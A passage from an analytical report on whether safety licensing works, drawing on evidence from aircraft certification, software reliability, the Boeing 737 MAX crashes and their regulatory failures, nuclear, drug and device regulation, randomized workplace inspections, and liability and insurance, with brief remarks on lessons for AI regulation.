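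But the two groups differ in other ways. The amateur-built aircraft were much newer, and their pilots knew them less well, although those who had accidents had flown more hours in total than the pilots of factory-built aircraft (a median of 1,000 against 810). Newness explains only part of the gap. About 18% of the amateur-built accidents happened in the first 40 hours of an aircraft's life, compared with 1% of the factory-built accidents. Excluding these early accidents reduces the overall accident rate of amateur-built aircraft from 2.2 times that of factory-built aircraft to about 1.9 times.

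If accidents in 2010 had the same mix of causes as in the decade as a whole, mechanical failures account for about 30% of the gap in fatal accidents between amateur-built and certified aircraft, and pilots losing control in flight account for about half. Certification should have its clearest effect on mechanical failures. If it prevented only the extra mechanical failures seen in amateur-built aircraft, its efficacy would be about 20%. It probably also prevents some losses of control, because the FAA checks how a certified design handles at low speed and the owner gets a proper flight manual, which many amateur-built aircraft lack. But an experienced factory would probably build a more reliable aircraft than a hobbyist even if no law required it to.

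An efficacy between 20% and 70% is therefore plausible for small aircraft. Some of the benefit might come from very simple checks. The NTSB found that many of the engine failures might not have happened if builders had needed to document a fuel system test before getting their airworthiness certificate.

None of this carries over easily to airliners. Airlines buy from experienced manufacturers, train their crews on each aircraft type and face ruinous publicity after a crash, so even without certification, airliners would probably be much safer than homemade aircraft.

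### Same aircraft, different countries

Countries vary widely in how well they enforce aviation rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits their laws, inspectors and licensing, and the FAA separately rates whether foreign regulators meet international standards. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by safety record. The risk of dying was far greater in the lowest tier than in the top tier, which includes the United States, the European Union, Japan and China.

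Airlines in the lowest tier fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models as airlines in the top tier, with the same type certificates, so the design review can't explain much of the difference in safety between countries. Maintenance, training, air traffic control and the oversight of airlines must matter more. The regulator's effect is still hard to isolate, because a government that can't pay for good inspectors usually can't pay for good radar or runways either.

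Comparing countries' safety records also can't show how much type certificates improve safety, because countries share aircraft designs, and passengers in badly regulated countries benefit from any safety that strict American and European reviews add. In the lowest tier, the risk also fell by about half in the latest period.

### Cooperation without a new license

In 1998 the FAA set out to cut the fatal accident rate of US airlines 80% by 2007. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which includes the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, did much of the work. Its members pool data on accidents and near misses, work out which causes matter most and agree on remedies such as new training or cockpit procedures. Companies adopt most of the remedies voluntarily. CAST claims that the risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

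The worldwide risk was halving every decade anyway. If the American risk would have halved too, the additional reduction was 66%. CAST probably deserves credit for less than that. The goal followed an unusually bad year, 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. The FAA also ordered airlines to install better terrain warning systems by 2005, so not all the safety measures were voluntary.

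Still, safety improved a lot while the basic system of certificates hardly changed. Something similar happened in the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, when companies began inspecting each other and the regulator could force reluctant ones to act. Airlines might share less about their mistakes if they had no regulator to satisfy, or if they expected the regulator to punish every mistake they admitted.

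### What testing can't show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

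A test without any failures doesn't help much either. By the rule of three, it would take three billion failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no other knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run for T hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

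T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Greater confidence would have to come from other reasons to trust the system.

Fixing each fault as it appears would take too long to bring a program up to the standard, because frequent faults show up first and each further improvement takes longer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

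Using several computers protects well against worn-out parts but less well against design errors, because identical computers all have the same errors. Even when separate teams write different programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Experiments have found that using different programs makes a system more reliable, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently.

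Regulators dealt with this by leaving software errors out of the one-in-a-billion calculation. Developers of critical flight software must instead follow prescribed practices for design, testing and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not show that the software is reliable enough. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) finds the basic problem still unsolved. Fast computers can now simulate an enormous amount of testing, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that other engineers had used their argument to defend the existing rules, on the grounds that nobody can ask for proof that is impossible to give. They would prefer regulators to state how confident they are and to accept that the answer may sometimes be "not very".

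### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Crashes caused by the failure of a critical system are nonetheless rare. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, calls this the aviation paradox and offers an explanation in his book *Rational Accidents*. He argues that FAA reviewers look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes won't make things worse, and assume that the new model will be about as reliable as the old ones. On his account, they do not really predict its reliability from tests and calculations.

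This works only if designs change slowly, because a specific lesson from one aircraft is useful only for aircraft that resemble it. According to Downer, manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. It also requires a lot of flying, because the faults that tests miss appear only in rare circumstances. Someone then has to investigate each failure and correct the design. Two crashes of the De Havilland Comet, an early British jet, revealed that cracks formed at the corners of its rectangular windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

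The good service record supports the overall target of less than one system-caused accident per 10 million hours, but it doesn't show that the calculations for individual failure conditions are right. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, which is enough to check the overall target but far too few to confirm that a particular failure condition occurs less than once per billion hours.

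Downer's main exception is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Its wings, alloys and cruising altitude were all new to civil aviation, and only 14 entered service. It had one fatal crash, in Paris in 2000, in about 50,000 flights by Downer's count. At a rate of one fatal crash per two million flights, the chance of at least one in that many flights would have been about 2.5%. This suggests that Concorde was less safe than that rate, but Downer chose the example knowing that it had crashed. Before the accident, Concorde had had no fatal crashes, so a simple count of deaths would have ranked it among the safest airliners.

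Certification arguably still matters under Downer's explanation, because it enforces the caution he describes. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can reuse much of the old evidence, while one that starts afresh must spend years proving everything again. Airworthiness directives require every operator to apply the lessons of a crash, so no airline can save money by ignoring them. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in space systems, where slow certification is one reason engineers keep using old computers.

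Manufacturers also have their own reasons for caution, since a reputation for unreliability can ruin an aircraft's sales. Military aircraft, which don't need civil certificates, adopt new technology sooner and are far less reliable. But air forces also accept more risk in exchange for performance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to licensing. Regulators were not always cautious either. They certified Concorde despite its novelty, and Downer thinks they would probably have refused if Britain and France had not invested so much political capital in it.

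Downer argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no regulator could fully enforce these habits. A rule can require closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but it can't define exactly what counts as a light modification. Much therefore depends on whether the company's managers are willing to give up profitable changes for safety benefits they can't quantify.

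Both sides seem partly right. Certification makes large changes expensive, which almost certainly prevents some crashes, but it can't ensure that engineers and reviewers recognize a small but dangerous change. It also gives companies a strong reason to keep extending old designs and to present significant changes as minor. Boeing extended an old design to develop the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

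## The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's own tests had pointed to the hazard as early as 2012, but Boeing held most of the information, and its employees did most of the reviewing on the FAA's behalf. The FAA did not stop the flights until after the second crash, though it could have done so after the first.

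### Software that trusted one sensor

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and gave it larger, more efficient engines. Because of their size and position, the nose tended to rise in some maneuvers. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing later made MCAS stronger to meet the FAA's rules on behavior near a stall, so a safety requirement contributed to the crashes.

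MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the sensor in use wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down during a normal climb. The pilots could correct this, but MCAS would then activate again. To stop it permanently, they had to cut the power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches.

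Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing originally intended MCAS only for extreme high-speed turns. In March 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds, where MCAS could move the stabilizer about four times as far as the original limit. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague replied "I don't think this is safety", but conceded that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer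 badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

Boeing already had the facts needed to find this hazard without a better test, but someone needed to put them together. It had known about the slow reaction since 2012, and in 2015 one of its engineers had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted.

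### Reviewers on Boeing's payroll

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Most aviation regulators delegate work this way because manufacturers have far more specialists. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the agency (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*).

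The FAA delegated more to Boeing as the review went on. By late 2013 it had handed Boeing 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules. Three years later Boeing had 79 of 91, and by March 2017 it had all 91. These figures come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, summarized in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself. The engineer who recommended giving it to Boeing did not know that the system had become more powerful.

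The inspector general and the House committee's staff found several other gaps between what Boeing knew and what it told the FAA:

| What people at Boeing knew | Since | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation | 2012 | Nothing, as far as investigators could find |
| MCAS had become much stronger at low speeds | March 2016 | FAA test pilots knew, but key safety engineers did not |
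| With the stronger version, a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic | 2016 | Boeing did not submit the assessment |
| False sensor readings and repeated activations worried a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA | June 2016 | The employee did not pass on the concerns |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | August 2017 | Boeing acknowledged this only after the first crash |

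At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the 2012 simulator result. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents that recorded it, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that not every failure to disclose broke the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Independent reviewers, such as outside auditors of AI models, would face less of that pressure but would still depend on what the applicant told them.

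### A new aircraft on an old certificate

The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 1967 design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show only that the changed parts, and any parts they affected, met the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it works well for separate changes. But the rule does not require anyone to analyze how all the changes interact across the whole aircraft, including its crew.

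The FAA also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not include MCAS, so reviewers concentrated on the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version of MCAS.

Boeing had strong reasons to make the changes look small. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 MAX aircraft, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

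Hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed thought MCAS still worked as originally designed. Most pilots therefore didn't know it existed.

The rule on modified aircraft also let Boeing argue that a modern crew-alerting system, common on new types since 1982, would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. Such a system helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to handle first, and might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

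### Two crashes in five months

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the two pilots struggled to control the aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told them to use the cutoff switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention using the switches.

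On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The near miss was too recent, and the maintenance log described it in too little detail, to help them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

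By then the MAX had had roughly two fatal accidents per million flights, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The previous generation of 737 had one per 10 million, a twentieth of that rate. The five-year average for airliners worldwide was one per 2.5 to 3 million, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, so the MAX's rate was five to six times the average.

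Two crashes are a small sample for estimating an accident rate. If the MAX had made about a million flights, an aircraft as safe as its predecessor would have had about a 0.5% chance of at least two fatal accidents over the same number of flights, and an average airliner about a 5% chance. The fact that the same fault caused both crashes is better evidence that the MAX was unusually dangerous.

### Why the MAX kept flying

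On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. The directive described what to do if the stabilizer moved on its own, but did not ground the aircraft. The agency then estimated that leaving the design unchanged would result in 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer.

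If each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, the projection amounts to one accident per 47 million flight hours. That is about 20 times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the FAA could not leave the software unchanged for decades.

The risk over the following months looked much smaller, because Boeing had delivered few of the aircraft. At the projected rate, a fleet of 300 aircraft would have had about a 0.7% chance of a fatal accident in the four months between the directive and the second crash. The FAA also expected its directive to help. It concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the instructions and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by saying the FAA had believed the directive was sufficient,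 Aerospace America reports.

The decision was defensible if those numbers were right, but they were probably far too optimistic. An underestimated risk is a much more likely explanation for the second crash than a 0.7% chance coming true. Boeing's 2012 simulator test gave reason to doubt that nearly every crew could react in time, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result, so this decision lacked the same information as the original review.

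FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS only in January 2019. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. According to Gates, their report was still with FAA managers when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, three days after the crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

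Grounding the MAX in November would have saved 157 lives. The FAA can't ground every aircraft type after a single crash, but it grounded the DC-10 after one in 1979. The MAX was a strong candidate because it was a new type with a suspected design fault that was poorly understood, and its fleet was small enough that a grounding would have disrupted relatively few flights.

### What the investigators blamed

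The international team put much of the blame on a process that examined changes piece by piece. Boeing had not updated key certification documents as MCAS changed, and the FAA had too few experienced engineers and very few experts on how pilots interact with machines. The team thought that extensive delegation could be safe with enough FAA involvement, but that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS had made an independent assessment impossible.

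The House committee's Democratic staff were much harsher. They blamed commercial pressure at Boeing, its assumptions about pilots and what they called a "culture of concealment". They found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan".

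In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticized the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old models and found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence.

A fourth group, set up by the Transportation Department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the proper process and considered the certification system effective overall, according to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*. The inspector general agreed that they had followed the process, but the House staff thought that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the system was broken.

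One failure is weak evidence of how many crashes certification prevents, and airliners have an excellent safety record overall. But that record comes largely from simpler aircraft. The international team warned that as systems become more complex, they interact in ways the rules don't anticipate, so complying with every rule provides less assurance. If the team is right, certification may prevent a smaller share of future accidents than of past ones.

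### Reform and the door-plug failure

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. These provisions directly address the withholding of information, but they do much less to make the FAA ground an aircraft sooner.

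The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month review. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. Staff investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that even during this review, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The next serious failure was a manufacturing error. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair and reinstalled it without the bolts that hold it in place. A senior supervisor at the same factory had warned Boeing in 2018 that pressure to speed up production was affecting quality and safety.

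The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. The inspector general later found weaknesses in how the agency identified and resolved production problems at Boeing, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

Since then the FAA has returned some authority to Boeing. The agency had taken over the final safety checks on each new MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing do all of them again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the agency had raised the production limit to 47 a month.

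The alternating weeks were a sensible test of delegation, and they gave the FAA more evidence than it had when it handed over the MCAS review. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its inspectors had a strong reason to be careful. The test also covered only whether finished aircraft were airworthy, not whether a Boeing engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw in a new design would now tell the FAA.

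In October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, under conditions Congress set in 2022. The requirements include an additional check on angle-of-attack readings.

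## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Licensing works well when an affordable test can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, but badly when harms are rare, slow to appear or hidden by the applicant. Nuclear, drug, device and aircraft licensing differ in how much of the risk can be tested and in how many chances there are to correct a mistake after approval. The evidence therefore supports a wide range of effectiveness rather than a single figure.

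### The four regimes side by side

| | Nuclear plants | Drugs | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority reviews | Design and safety analysis, then the running plant | Trial results for each new drug | Clinical data for high-risk devices, similarity to an older device for many others | Design, factory, each aircraft, airline and crew |
| Hazards that are visible before use | Faulty parts, known accident paths | Fast or common poisoning | Design errors, poor instructions | Weak structures, failing parts |
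| Hazards that are hard to see | Extreme floods, shared causes, slow corrosion | Rare or delayed harm, extra cases of common diseases | Wear inside the body, later manufacturing faults | Software errors, interactions between changes |
| Comparable units | 95 US reactors, 415 worldwide | About 22 new US drugs a year, many with very large numbers of users | 309 new devices in the main study | Few new designs, but tens of millions of flights a year |
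| Near misses or early warnings | About 7 US near misses a year | Safety action on about a third of new drugs | Recalls of 11% to 16% of devices in two fields | Frequent, and airlines pool their reports |
| Can the authority stop the harm once it appears? | After a near miss, but hardly after a meltdown | Yes, for future patients | Yes, but implants are hard to remove | Yes, by grounding the type |
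| Best evidence of effect | Far fewer near misses since 1980; 42% fewer minor incidents after much longer reviews | Two historical disasters; more safety problems in drugs approved near a deadline | Up to 66% fewer first alerts and recalls under stricter approval, probably under 50% | 20% to 70% fewer fatal accidents in small aircraft |
| Strength of that evidence | Weak, because several causes changed together | Strong for fast poisons, otherwise fair | Fair, though companies chose where to apply first | Weak, with no comparison group for airliners |

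The warnings in the table differ in whether people are hurt before others are warned. A reactor near miss usually hurts nobody. Drugs and implants injure people one at a time, so injuries to the first patients warn everyone else.

### Visible and hidden hazards

A hazard that is ten times rarer takes a test ten times larger to find. Drug companies can run a trial of 3,000 patients and occasionally one of 30,000, but nobody can run billions of hours of test flights or build spare reactors to see how they fail. When a hazard is too rare to find by testing, the reviewer relies more on arguments about the product than on measurements of it.

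Concealment can turn a visible hazard into a hidden one, as happened with Boeing's 2012 simulator test of MCAS.

Judging licensing mainly by Fukushima, Vioxx and the 737 MAX would understate its benefits, because an effective license prevents most of the accidents that tests can predict, and those that still happen come mostly from hazards that tests miss. Suppose tests can reveal 80% of a technology's risk, and a license removes 90% of that part and 10% of the rest. The license then removes 74% of the total risk, but hidden hazards cause 69% of the remaining accidents, so someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that the license was nearly useless.

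The same arithmetic shows why a success rate from one industry may not apply to another. If tests can reveal only 20% of the risk, the same license has an efficacy of 26%, even if the reviewers are as good and the rules as strict.

Timing also matters, because a regulator who is unsure before approval can wait without exposing the public, while waiting after approval leaves the product in use. Frances Kelsey's doubts kept thalidomide off the American market, but the FDA, the NRC and the FAA, similarly unsure, left Vioxx on sale, Davis-Besse running and the MAX flying. Withdrawing permission would have imposed a large and certain cost on a company to prevent an accident that might never happen.

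### Learning from accidents

Airliners and American reactors both became far safer over decades in which the basic licenses stayed in place, so the existence of a license can't by itself explain the improvement. Much of it probably came from investigating failures and using the findings to change designs, training and rules.

For example, the NRC reports that analysts in its near-miss program started with 165 event reports from companies for 2024. They screened out 141, examined the other 24 closely and found nine near misses. A tenth came from an inspection. The analysts also look for patterns across years. In near misses linked to inspection findings, they found that the most important failures were largely due to inadequate procedures and to company programs that had not corrected known problems.

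In the United States, aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in 20 years, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The FAA credits oversight based on shared data, including voluntary reports. It is assessing its own work, and with so few crashes, one bad year can change the percentage a lot. Still, data-based oversight fits the timing of the decline better than the review of new designs does, since airlines were flying many of the same models throughout.

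Better technology could also explain the fall in accidents, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of learning. Engineers already had terrain warning technology when an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, but the FAA first required airliners to carry it because of that crash.

Learning from failures works only when they are informative and survivable. Airlines have had many such failures and reactors have had fewer, though near misses partly make up for the shortage. Such learning offers very little protection against a hazard whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

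### Does the license make the learning possible?

Defenders of licensing can reply that the improvement from learning is itself an effect of the license. Companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet, including lawsuits and bad publicity. On this view, they report and fix failures because a regulator could otherwise take away their right to operate.

This is largely true. Reactor operators file event reports because the NRC requires them to, and the inspection that produced the tenth near miss of 2024 concerned a condition the company had not reported. Even confidential reporting can depend on a license. NASA runs a system through which pilots report their own mistakes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a suspension, which is an incentive only because the FAA has the power to suspend pilots.

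But some of this can be done without a license. Operators representing 99% of US airline operations voluntarily contributed safety data to a shared database, according to NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency. The NTSB, which investigates airline crashes, issues no licenses and can only recommend changes.

By contrast, American car manufacturers certify their own models, without government approval before sale, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears later. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by roughly three quarters since the mid-1960s. Seat belts, better roads and less drunk driving account for much of that decline, so it doesn't measure what recalls achieve, but it does show that safety can improve greatly over the long run without approval before sale.

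Defenders of licensing are right that someone must be able to compel reports and repairs, but that power doesn't require advance permission. Advance permission gives the regulator more leverage, because it applies when the company most wants something from the regulator and before the public is exposed. If the alternative is no regulation, a license should get credit for the reports and repairs it compels, but if the alternative is a regime of inspections and recalls, it should get credit only for what the earlier review adds. That added effect is much harder to find in the data.

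### Randomly assigned inspections

The cleanest evidence on safety enforcement comes from workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterward, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

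In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why random selection matters. Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Those places tend to be more dangerous than average, which makes inspections look harmful. Their injury rates also tend to fall back after a spike, with or without an inspection, which makes inspections look helpful. The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator, because an inspection can make a firm record more of its injuries in those logs but doesn't affect claims in this way. After the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants heavily for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled.

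The study was not quite a randomized trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its firms and had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. For these reasons, the Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate.

A larger study of a federal program avoided the missing-list problem, and its main result was weaker. OSHA used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, which implies a 4% reduction at those that were. The result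 just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The true effect may be larger, because inspectors visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) put the reduction from each inspection at 9% over five years. An advantage of the 3% figure is that the researchers committed to the analysis in advance. A reduction of 3% to 10% seems a fair reading of the two studies together. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used a cutoff in the federal program that sharply raised the chance of an inspection, and also found a reduction, of about 1.6 serious cases per 100 full-time workers.

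These results don't measure the effect of licensing, because firms in both groups needed no advance approval from the safety agency. Both groups also had to follow the same rules and knew that an inspector might come, so the 9.4% is the effect of one additional visit. Levine points out that the method can't detect the effect that the threat of a visit has elsewhere. The whole regime of rules and inspections might achieve far more.

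The studies also concern frequent accidents. By the method used earlier for core melts, detecting a 9.4% reduction takes about 1,700 expected accidents in each group. Getting a firm to put a guard on a saw is also quite different from trying to imagine how a reactor might fail. The larger fall in costs in California might mean that inspections are best at preventing the worst injuries. But a few expensive claims can make up most of the total, and the federal trial, which counted only serious injuries, did not find a larger effect.

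How a regulator chooses which sites to inspect may matter as much as how many it inspects. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searches across US federal agencies for models that an AI regulator might follow. It reports some evidence that stricter regulation goes with better safety performance, measuring strictness by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in each agency's regulations.

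That evidence is a single doctoral dissertation from 2008, which found that heavily regulated facilities did more to prevent pollution than lightly regulated ones. The heavily regulated facilities were also larger, and large firms can afford environmental managers whatever the rules require. The dissertation did not count words in regulations, and preventing pollution is not the same as preventing accidents. Anderson-Samways and colleagues note that their word count doesn't measure enforcement. The NRC, FDA and FAA all score at the 97th or 98th percentile, so the count couldn't explain differences between the regimes compared here even if the relationship were real.

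### Liability and insurance

Fear of lawsuits also makes companies careful, so some of the safety credited to licenses may come from liability instead. Rogers's study of devices that lost both their review requirement and their protection from lawsuits suggests that this effect can be large.

But liability can also shift responsibility from one party to another. A 1994 law exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that age limit to estimate the law's effect on accidents. The end of liability was associated with about a 13.6% lower probability of an accident, according to the passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Pilots seem to have flown a little less and changed how they flew, presumably because they could no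 longer count on suing the manufacturer. Removing liability can reduce accidents in this way only when the likely victims control the risk, which people who live near a reactor do not.

For the largest accidents, the more serious problem is that the company can't pay. In Shavell's model, a firm that spends x on precautions has an accident with probability p(x). The accident does harm h, the victims sue successfully with probability q, and the firm can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses x to minimize

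x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The best choice for society minimizes x + p(x) × h. The firm will make the same choice only if victims always sue and the firm can pay for all the harm.

Shavell's numerical example shows how much a firm's incentive to prevent accidents can weaken when it expects to pay for only part of the harm. Each additional $10 of precautions cuts the probability of an accident by about 63%, so the probability a firm accepts is inversely proportional to what it expects to pay if an accident happens. A firm with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued expects to pay $30,000 for an accident that does $100,000 of harm, so it accepts 3.3 times the ideal probability. On the same assumptions, a company worth $100 billion that could do $1 trillion of harm would accept at least ten times the ideal probability.

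In Shavell's model, when firms can pay for most of the harm they cause, the best policy is a fairly lenient rule combined with liability, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the rule requires. When firms can pay for little of the harm, liability doesn't lead them to do more than the rule requires. Shavell gives nuclear accidents and the mass use of harmful drugs as examples of losses that could exceed a company's assets.

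The model is a good argument for regulating catastrophic risks, but not evidence that regulation reduces them. Its regulator can't observe how dangerous each firm is and sets one standard for all, so the most dangerous firms still take too little care. Liability would normally correct some of that, but it can't do so for the largest harms.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets in 2001. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then produced less and their environmental records improved substantially. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the market, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Insurers in effect ran a private licensing system by refusing cheap cover to the firms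 most likely to cause damage.

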